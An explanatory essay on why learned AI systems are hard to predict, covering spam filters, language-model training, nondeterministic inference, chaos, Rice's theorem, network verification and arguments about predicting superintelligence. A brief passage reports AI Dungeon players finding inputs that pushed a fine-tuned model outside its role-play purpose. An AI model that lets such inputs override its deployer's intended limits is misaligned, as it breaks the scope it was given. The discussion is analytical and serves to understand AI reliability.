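# Unpredictability in Learned AI Systems: Why It Causes Concern and Whether It Is New

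## How learned systems are made and what there is to predict about them

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are trained. A computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does well on examples, and no programmer writes out what it should do in each case. The system's makers therefore cannot foresee much of what it does, and some of them hold that this sets AI apart from all earlier technology. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), for example, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

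How unpredictable learned AI systems are depends on what one is trying to predict. It helps to know first how they are made.

### A spam filter, written and trained

People write the steps of a conventional program and can read them as instructions. A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from numbers that training adjusts. The programmer Paul Graham built an email filter both ways and described the attempts in *A Plan for Spam* (2002).

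For about six months he wrote rules. One crude rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages that the filter takes for spam). The last few percent of spam was harder to catch, and the stricter he made the rules, the more innocent mail they blocked. Because he had written every rule himself, he could find the line responsible when the filter blocked a message.

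Then he tried something else. He gathered about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 innocent ones, and had a short program count how often each word occurred in each pile. ("Word" includes scraps of formatting code and the like.) If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* innocent ones, the program gives it a spam probability of

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

and keeps the result between 0.01 and 0.99. A word that turns up 40 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 innocent messages gets 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 0.67. When a new message arrives, the program picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

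*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅))

The filter marks a message as spam if *P* exceeds 0.9. On Graham's mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages.

Graham still set several of the filter's values himself. He doubled the count for innocent mail so that the filter would err towards letting messages through, and by trial and error he settled on a probability of 0.4 for words that had not appeared in the training mail. He also chose the limit of fifteen words and the threshold of 0.9. But the program calculated the probabilities of ordinary words from the mail, and some of them surprised him. "ff0000", the web code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. "Describe" had not occurred in any of the 4,000 spams, so it was strong evidence that a message was innocent. Training the same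 program on somebody else's mail produces a different filter, although the program's instructions stay the same.

Learned systems need not be opaque, where "opaque" means that a system's makers or users cannot follow how it works even when they can see every part. Graham thought the trained spam filter was easier to understand than the rule-based filters of the time. Each number in it is a probability with a plain meaning, whereas the rule-based filters added up penalty points that even their developers could not interpret. Language models, by contrast, contain billions of numbers, and hardly any of them has a meaning that a person could read off.

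### How a language model is made

A language model is a learned system that takes in text and continues it. The public knows little about how companies build the most advanced ones, so a smaller model with complete records makes a better example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents such a model, built by the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. The records cover the data, the code and even the days lost to crashes.

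The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights. When training starts, the weights are more or less random and the model's output is gibberish.

Pretraining comes first. People collect and clean a very large body of text, in this case web pages, academic papers, computer code and more. The network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and for each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight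 would reduce the loss, moves the weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. For the larger Olmo 3, this continued over 5.5 trillion tokens and took about six weeks on up to 1,024 specialised chips. The team then did two parallel training runs, each on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, merged the two resulting models, and trained the merged model further on long documents.

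This first stage of training produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes such a model as having "knowledge without behavior", meaning that it can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer a question. Developers address this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They collect instructions paired with good answers, and the same loss-lowering procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like these more likely.

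The next stage of training uses reward, a score that determines which outputs become more frequent. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a method in which people compare answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the language model's weights so that answers the second network scores highly become more probable. A newer variant trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without the second network. For mathematics and programming, software can check the answer and supply the score. In every version, reward can make a rare kind of attempt common, as *What Broke & Why* points out, but it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

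Finally, the developer builds the model into a product by adding a chat window, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps web access, and then releases it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, and they keep making adjustments after release as users find problems.

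People control the ingredients and procedure of training. The Olmo team chose the layout of the network, the mix of texts, the examples, the scoring rules and the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, but training set the weights themselves. The team had to measure the loss and test scores and observe how the finished model responded, and often they could not work out beforehand which settings would give the best results. For fine-tuning, they ran four learning rates side by side for 36 hours, then spent about half a day on evaluation, merging and checks. Ettinger and colleagues say they have to experiment because the theory of these later stages, especially reward training, is less developed. After the first release, they continued their best reward run for another 21 days, and the model improved again.

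### Four things one might want to predict

The word "unpredictable" is imprecise when applied to learned systems, because a forecaster might want to predict the exact output for one input, the failure rate over many inputs, the outcome in the world, or the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes forecasting AI behaviour as a research field of its own, makes similar distinctions between single queries and batches, short and long horizons, and existing and hypothetical systems.

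Nobody can write out in advance the page a language model will produce in response to a new request, and most users would have little reason to request a page they could already write out. By contrast, anyone who has the table of word probabilities for Graham's spam filter can work out by hand how it will classify a given message.

The failure rate is the share of uses in which a system does something it should not, and we can know it accurately even when we can't predict the next case. Casinos rely on the same fact. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, and a $1 bet on red either wins or loses $1. A handout from the University of Regina gives the player's average result as 18/38 − 20/38 = −1/19, a loss of about 5.3 cents a bet. The average result over *n* bets has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√*n* dollars. Over 100 bets this is 10 cents a bet, about twice the casino's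 edge, so the casino may well lose money. Over a million bets it is a tenth of a cent, and the casino can count on winning about $52,600, give or take a thousand or two. The average doesn't help anyone predict the next spin. *Practical Casino Math* puts the odds of ten reds in a row at about one in 1,758, but even after such a run, the chance of red on the eleventh spin is still 18/38.

But the inputs to a learned system change, whereas a roulette wheel stays the same. Graham expected spammers to alter their wording as filters improved, so his filter's rate of 5 misses in 1,000 on the mail of 2002 might not hold for 2003. Single outcomes are usually harder to predict than overall rates, but with his filter the verdict on a given email is easy to compute and the next year's failure rate is unknown.

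An average success rate also doesn't show when a system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all have the same average success, 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two more on both together, while the last two follow no simple pattern of road and weather. A passenger can check the map to decide whether to take the first car, but has only the 62.5% to go on with either of the last two. The paper recommends that developers put knowing the conditions under which a system works ahead of raw performance. That is a strong demand, but it seems right for anyone deciding whether to use a system on a particular occasion.

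The effects of a learned system depend on people as well as on the system itself. Graham noticed that as a spam filter gets better, its users stop looking through the blocked mail, so wrongly blocked messages become rarer but each one is more dangerous than it was under a worse filter. Language models leave still more room for surprises of this kind because people can type anything into them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the game *AI Dungeon*, whose makers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which tests of its fantasy storytelling would not have revealed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk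 afterwards.

The most reliable guide to models that do not exist yet is the loss, which falls along regular curves (scaling laws) as developers add weights, data and computing power. But the loss is an average over a vast range of text, and developers mostly care about particular abilities, which are harder to predict. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average because single points vary more than broad means. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, uses a similar distinction to explain how scientists can project the climate fifty years ahead when nobody can forecast the weather a few weeks ahead. It notes that nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but that the average for men in industrialised countries was, with high confidence, about 75.

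### Predicting and explaining

Being able to explain a failure afterward is no evidence that anyone could have foreseen it. One spam got past Graham's filter because it contained "perl", "python" and "scripting", which were almost certain signs of legitimate mail for him because he worked with programming languages. It also contained "morris", the name of a friend. The probabilities of the individual words fully explain the error. Graham might have guessed that a message like this would get through someday, but he couldn't have predicted this particular one.

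Hindsight also makes it harder to judge what was predictable. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb lists this as one feature of rare, momentous events: people explain them afterwards and then believe they were predictable. An engineer who traces an AI failure to its cause can easily make the same mistake. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel, where the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, whatever an inquiry later finds.

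People can also predict a system's behavior without understanding how it works. Someone who has watched the first of the six cars drive on a few hundred roads can predict its failures from the bends alone, without knowing how its software steers. Testers can ask a language model several thousand medical questions, count the wrong answers and estimate its error rate on similar questions, without being able to interpret any of its weights.

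Forecasts of this kind, though, depend on counting observed cases. If a failure never appears in a thousand trials, it is uncommon on inputs like those tested, but it may still be common on other kinds of input. To predict what happens on those, a forecaster would have to reason from how the system works, so ignorance of the mechanism hinders prediction most there. This is why Amodei puts so much hope in interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.

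## Predictable in principle and predictable in practice

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned that the Engine could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Even so, a computer that only follows orders can surprise the person who programs it.

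Lovelace herself did not go that far. In the same notes, she suggested using the Engine to calculate the motion of the moon. Astronomers had worked out about 295 coefficients for it, but their results agreed exactly on only 101. Whoever set up the Engine for this calculation would know every step in advance but would still have to wait for the answer.

Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, discussed Lovelace's remark in an essay on whether machines can think. He answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this was largely because he had calculated too little, or too hastily, to know what to expect. He thought the claim rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows everything that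 follows from it. For example, anyone who can multiply knows enough to find the two prime factors of 8,051, but most people would have to do some work to find that they are 83 and 97.

"Predictable" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A system is predictable in principle if its behaviour follows from facts that a predictor with unlimited time and computing power could use. It is predictable in practice if real people can forecast what it will do, in time to act, and with less effort than running it and watching. Most learned systems come close to being predictable in principle but fall well short of being predictable in practice, at least in their exact outputs.

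### A trained network is fixed arithmetic

Once training is over, the weights of a neural network stay the same, and using the network means doing sums with them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving things about networks, deals with a common type in which each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and adds them up. The unit passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The smallest example in the paper has one input, two units in the middle and one output. With weights of 1 and −1, such a network calculates

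output = max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

An input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and an input of −2 gives 0 − 2 = −2. The output always equals the input, as anyone can check by considering positive and negative numbers separately.

A language model does the same kind of thing on a far larger scale, with somewhat more complicated functions. To produce one token it uses each weight for roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations. A person who did one operation a second, day and night, would take

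200,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 seconds a year ≈ 6,300 years

to find the next token. A page of 700 tokens would take more than four million years. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which shortens the wait without making it bearable.) Nothing in this calculation is hidden or mysterious. Each step is simple enough for a schoolchild, and the result is fixed before the person starts.

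A computer can do the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second, but that amounts to running the system. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse because they have a method that gives the date without waiting for the moon to get there. Nobody has a method like this for predicting the text a language model will write. Running a copy to see what the original will write takes as much computation as running the original, and it shows the result for only one input.

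Running a copy first can still be useful if a developer knows the exact input in advance and the real system can wait. The developer can then read the copy's output and decide whether to go ahead. But developers mostly want to know how a system will respond to requests that nobody has typed yet. Testing a copy is also harder when the system acts in the world, because the copy would need to receive the same replies from people and other computers as the original will.

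### Where randomness comes in

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, which seems hard to square with fixed arithmetic. Much of the variation is deliberate. The network gives each possible token a score, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, token *i* has the probability

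*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (exp(*z*₁/*T*) + exp(*z*₂/*T*) + …)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73, and at a temperature of 0.5 it has a probability of 0.88. This probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, and at zero the software always picks that token. Even the random draws usually come from a deterministic program, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same "seed".

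At temperature zero, a model should always give the same response to the same prompt. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was run 1,000 times, and the completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

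The differences start with rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics chip, gives the same result down to the last digit. The main cause of the differences is therefore not that the chip's parallel processors may finish in a different order each time, as engineers had often assumed.

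A model's output can vary with the number of other customers using it. A server handles requests in batches, and the fastest order for the additions depends on how many requests are in the batch. When traffic rises or falls, that order changes, and so do the last digits of the scores for each possible next token. This usually has no effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different token.

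The company rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 completions then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% after building these routines into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The slowdown is a good reason to leave such a feature off, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes an ongoing problem in which a prompt can produce one text when the server processes it alone and another when it processes it in a batch.

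The amount of variation between runs depends a good deal on the task. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation vanished on the competition and was close to zero on the larger set. In one case that they traced, two runs diverged when one chose "know" as the next word and the other chose "have". In one of those runs, the chosen word was a hundredth of a percentage point more probable than the alternative.

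Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on identical hardware. Depending on the model and the test, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts. On a set of programming tasks, one model wrote exactly the same text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but both versions of its code passed or both failed the tests 97.6% of the time. So an observer may be unable to predict exactly which program the model will write but still predict fairly well whether it will work. Results were less stable on school mathematics problems, where switching formats changed whether the same model's answer was correct for 19% of prompts.

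Making a model's output repeatable does not make it predictable in advance. After the fix, all 1,000 accounts of Feynman's life agreed, but somebody still had to run the model once to find out what it would write. Turing had already given a purer example, which involved no chance. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Someone who had the program could have worked out the answers, so the machine's predictability depended on who was predicting and what information they had.

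### What the theoretical limits prove

Writers on AI often cite results from mathematics and computer science to argue that its behaviour must be unpredictable. These results are sound, or at least serious, but each supports a weaker conclusion than people tend to draw.

Take sensitivity to small changes, the mark of what mathematicians call chaos. In a chaotic system two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially. If the gap at the start is *δ*₀, then after *t* steps it is about

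*δ*ₜ ≈ *δ*₀ · e^(*λt*)

where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. With *λ* = 0.1, an error of one part in a million grows to the size of the thing itself in about 138 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately buys only another 69 steps. This is why better instruments extend weather forecasts so slowly.

Language models behave in a similar but not identical way. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, took a small reasoning model, switched off random sampling and made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. In roughly nine-tenths of the pairs of runs they compared, both runs chose the same tokens for a while, and the gap between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the texts quickly diverged. The gap grew in jumps, so exponential curves mostly fitted it badly, and the researchers also counted how many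 tokens passed before the first difference. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the rate at which early errors grow during text generation as unmeasured. "Chaos" may turn out to be the right word, but for now it is mainly a description of the behaviour.

Chaos inside a model does not always reach its text. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes an artificial set-up in which a small model's output returns to it as a blend of tokens instead of a single chosen one. In one case the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so small differences in the internal numbers doubled about every eight steps. No approximate calculation could have followed those numbers for long, but the most probable text was easy to predict because it kept repeating the same seven tokens in a loop.

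Models also differ from the weather in that anyone with access to one can copy its weights and prompt without error, whereas meteorologists cannot measure the whole atmosphere exactly. Sensitivity therefore doesn't prevent exact prediction by someone who repeats the whole calculation in the same order. But it does make predictions less reliable when they are based on approximate knowledge, which is the kind users generally have, such as how the model answered a slightly different question yesterday.

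The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after many steps is to compute all the steps before it. A lamp that switches on or off every second is not irreducible, because anyone can work out its state after a million seconds by checking whether a million is even. Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule produces each row from the one above. Under his "rule 30", a cell turns black if its left-hand neighbour was black and both the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour were white, or if the left-hand neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. When the first row contained a single black cell, Wolfram could find no regularity in the column of cells below it. He concluded that many such processes are computationally irreducible.

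Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites irreducibility as a reason to expect AI to be unpredictable. Irreducibility does describe waiting for a model to finish a long text, since each token depends on those before it. But Wolfram relied heavily on experiments with simple rules and did not prove that trained networks lack shortcuts. Even a process with no shortcut to its details may have one to its broad outline. Yampolskiy quotes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who built simpler systems that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of irreducible ones while ignoring the small-scale detail. The programming tasks above are a modest example, since the text was much harder to predict than the test result.

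Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "yes" at some point. It proves that no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. If somebody had a reliable checker for printing "yes", they could take any program and write a second one that runs the first silently and then prints "yes". The second program prints "yes" only if the first one eventually stops, so the checker would reveal whether any given program ever stops. Mathematicians have known since 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

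The theorem applies equally to programs that people wrote and programs that came out of training, so it can't explain why learned systems are harder to predict than conventional ones. It also rules out only a method that works for all programs, and people can still prove things about particular ones. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a simple noughts-and-crosses program, which a person can verify completely from its source code. Running a program often establishes less than reading its code, because a program that has not printed "yes" after a week may still print it later. Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian therefore overstate the limit when they write, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that there are fundamental limits to verifying that code will always satisfy desirable properties unless we execute it and observe its behaviour.

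Rice's theorem does not apply to a network whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length. Such a network has a finite number of possible inputs and stops after a limited amount of arithmetic, so a predictor with unlimited time could try every input and list the results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, the list would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. Yampolskiy remarks in passing that controlling deterministic systems is a "theoretically solvable" problem. This is presumably true of such a network, but only in the sense that the list would count as a solution.

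The theorem may still apply to an agent, meaning here a language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly and that can save notes or files and read them later. If the memory can grow without limit, the whole system can in principle carry out any computation that any program can, and the theorem applies to it in full. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to real agents either, but that doesn't help anyone predict what an agent will do next.

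### Proving things about a network

It is possible to prove a statement about a whole range of inputs at once, without trying each one. For example, we can prove that the output of the two-unit network above always equals its input, because two cases cover every possible input.

Each unit of this type either passes its total on or gives zero, so the number of possible combinations doubles with every added unit. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues asked whether, for a given network, some input within certain limits leads to an output within certain limits, such as a forbidden one. Checking a proposed input is easy, since one only has to run the network. But they proved that no shortcut is likely to make it easy, in general, to find such an input or show that none exists.

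Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzles, each variable is 0 or 1, and each clause names three variables, or their opposites, at least one of which must be 1. A single unit is enough to test a clause:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

If all three *q*s are 0, *y* is 0, and if one or more of them is 1, *y* is 1. Adding up the *y*s gives the number of clauses satisfied. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output the total number of clauses. A quick way of verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. In technical terms, the verification problem is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, no method can handle all networks in a time that grows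 only moderately with their size.

This result concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that can often skip most of the units in its search. They applied it to 45 networks of 300 units each, from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, among other things, that the advice will always be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and will never be if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Unlike a statistical test, such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried.

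Earlier tools built for the purpose had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, so this was real progress. A language model is many orders of magnitude larger, but the main obstacle may be specifying what to verify. Unlike "far enough away", which can be stated in feet, "harmful advice" can't be translated into limits on a network's output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that general-purpose models come with no specification against which anyone could verify them.

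### Predicting something cleverer than oneself

The limits so far apply to stupid machines as much as to clever ones. Yampolskiy also offers a proof that is specifically about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He sets out to show that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know what it is trying to achieve. The argument runs as follows:

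1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is as smart as that, so the supposition is false.

Someone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions can make the same decisions only if they predict in time and without help. A person with the weights and several million years could predict every word of the system's output by arithmetic, without being clever or understanding the subject. A person with a second copy of the system could do it at once. Yampolskiy could answer that the person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence. That seems right, but then his proof covers only what people can predict in their heads and leaves open what they can predict with computers.

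The third step has a larger gap. Matching a few of somebody's decisions doesn't make a person their equal. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal reply. To get from "the same decisions" to "as smart", the person has to match all the decisions, or nearly all. So the proof refutes only the supposition that a person can predict every decision, which means the person will get at least one wrong. The person might still predict ninety-nine decisions out of a hundred, or all the decisions that somebody's safety depends on.

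Read narrowly, Yampolskiy's wording allows for this, because "precisely and consistently" is a demanding standard and he grants that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible. But he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. To support that, he would need to show that the decisions people cannot foresee include dangerous ones, and his proof does not identify which decisions they are. The proof also does not explain the unpredictability of existing systems, since a system can baffle people without being smarter than they are, as the program on the Manchester computer did.

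The better insight behind the proof is Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In Yampolskiy's version, a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one, so the designers of a system more capable than themselves must approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do. Chess is the standard example. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict that it would try to win, but not which move it would make on each turn. If they had been able to work out its moves themselves, they could have played at its level.

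Deep Blue's victory was less certain at the time than the story suggests. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version the year before, and Deep Blue won the 1997 match by only 3½ to 2½. The example is much clearer today, because chess programs are so far ahead of people that anyone can predict the result of a game against a human champion, though not the moves. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less able to predict its next move but more able to predict that it will win. This is called Vingean uncertainty.

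Chess is a favourable case, though, because the goal is known, the rules never change, and nothing on the board can hurt anybody. Yampolskiy objects that in most real tasks there are many routes to a given result and people would find most of them unacceptable, so forecasting the result alone is not enough. Sometimes the goal itself is vague or unknown.

How well people can predict the limits of a system cleverer than they are seems to depend on how well they understand the field it is working in. Chemistry is well understood, so one can be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. People understand human psychology much less well, and they keep discovering new ways to manipulate one another that surprise the victims. Those who expect the worst also point out that nobody in the tenth century could have listed what people in the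 twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. In poorly understood fields, a forecast that a system "could not possibly" find a way deserves little trust.

### Opacity, and a definition of predictability

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more exact definition of opacity in work on scientific computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge of it. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. By this standard, the word probabilities in Graham's spam filter were not opaque to him, while a calculation that takes 6,300 years for each token is essentially opaque to people, who live for about eighty years. The simulations Humphreys had in mind were mostly conventional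 programs, so this kind of opacity did not begin with machine learning.

Opacity and unpredictability are separate, as Turing saw when he imagined machines that learn. He expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. To cover the teacher's kind of prediction, predictability has to be defined by results rather than by knowledge of the machine's inner workings.

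*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* supplies one. (Armed forces have their own definitions for weapons.) The paper starts from the observation that a phenomenon may look unpredictable until somebody with a better method, or more patience, finds the pattern. It therefore defines unpredictability relative to a set of predictors with a limited budget of time, data and computing power:

*Q* = the minimum, over all predictors *p̂* that the budget *b* allows, of the average of *S*(*p̂*(*V* | *H*), *v*)

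*H* is everything that has happened so far, including the system, its user and the task. *V* is what the predictor forecasts, such as whether the answer will be correct or the journey safe, and *v* is the outcome. *S* is a penalty for bad forecasts. A common choice is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Q* is the average penalty of the best predictor within the budget, so a lower *Q* means a more predictable system.

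If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads on every toss. The penalty, measured as squared error, is 0.3² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.7² = 0.49 when it lands tails. The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the tosses are truly random, no amount of resources can reduce this average.

Now suppose a deterministic language model answers 70% of a set of medical questions correctly. Someone who knows only this rate will also have an average penalty of 0.21. Suppose further that a third of the questions involve arithmetic, and that the model gets 20% of those right and 95% of the others. A predictor that forecasts 20% for the arithmetic questions and 95% for the rest has an average penalty of about 0.085. With unlimited computing power the penalty would fall to zero, because the weights determine the model's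 answer to every question. The coin and the model look equally unpredictable to a casual observer, but much of the uncertainty about the model comes from the observer's limited knowledge and computing power. The paper notes more generally that any fully deterministic system has zero unpredictability for a predictor without limits, and that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice.

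The definition requires a forecast of success or safety, not of the output itself. This suits how people use language models. A company that asks for a marketing speech doesn't need to know the wording beforehand, but it does want to know that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive. Predicting whether it will do so may be much easier than writing the speech. The forecaster may be a person, the system itself or a second model trained on past successes and failures.

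A system with a low *Q* may still not be worth having, since one that fails every time is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore looks for a "validity envelope", the widest set of conditions under which a system performs above a chosen standard and forecasts of its performance are accurate to within a chosen margin. Users rely on the system only under those conditions and otherwise do the job another way.

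The timing of the forecast also matters. Some predictors use only the request, before the system runs. Others judge whether the system's output is fit to use, as a filter does when it checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Judging a finished answer is easier than predicting it, and may be enough for a single reply. It helps less with an agent that takes hundreds of steps, some of them irreversible, because a step that looks harmless by itself may lead to a harmful one later.

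## How training produces behaviour nobody chose

The developers of a learned system choose its training examples and rewards, and they often know roughly what behaviour will result. But the examples determine how the system behaves only on inputs that resemble them, and a reward can favour behaviour its designers never considered.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a spam filter uses only two facts about a message: whether it contains a link and whether it arrived at night. In the training mail, every spam message contained a link and arrived at night, while every legitimate message had no link and arrived by day. The rules "links mean spam" and "night means spam" both sort all this mail correctly. They give different answers for a message with a link that arrives at noon, and the training mail provides no basis for choosing between them.

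The rule that training arrives at may depend on the numbers it started from. Let *x*₁ be 1 if a message contains a link and 0 if it doesn't, let *x*₂ be 1 if it arrived at night and 0 if it didn't, and let the filter calculate

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5. The training target is 1 for spam and 0 for innocent mail. Innocent training mail scores 0 whatever the weights are, and spam scores exactly 1 whenever the two weights add up to 1, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training mail perfectly. Since *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal in the training mail, every step of training changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and weights that start at −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8. The first filter gives the noon message 0.7 and blocks it, and the second gives it 0.2 and lets it through.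 Both filters have a loss of zero, and they differ only because their random starting weights were different.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They repeated training runs in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The resulting models did about equally well on the standard tests, but their results differed on stress tests, which might use distorted images or look at one group of patients at a time. The researchers found some sign of this in every field they tried.

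A more familiar kind of failure happens when the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was informative in those photographs, so any well-trained copy of the network would have used it, and someone looking through the photographs could have foreseen the problem. When a training procedure is underspecified, failures are much harder to foresee from the photographs, because two copies trained on the same ones may fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues propose testing directly for each behaviour that matters and designing training to favour the right kind of rule. Their experiments suggest that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

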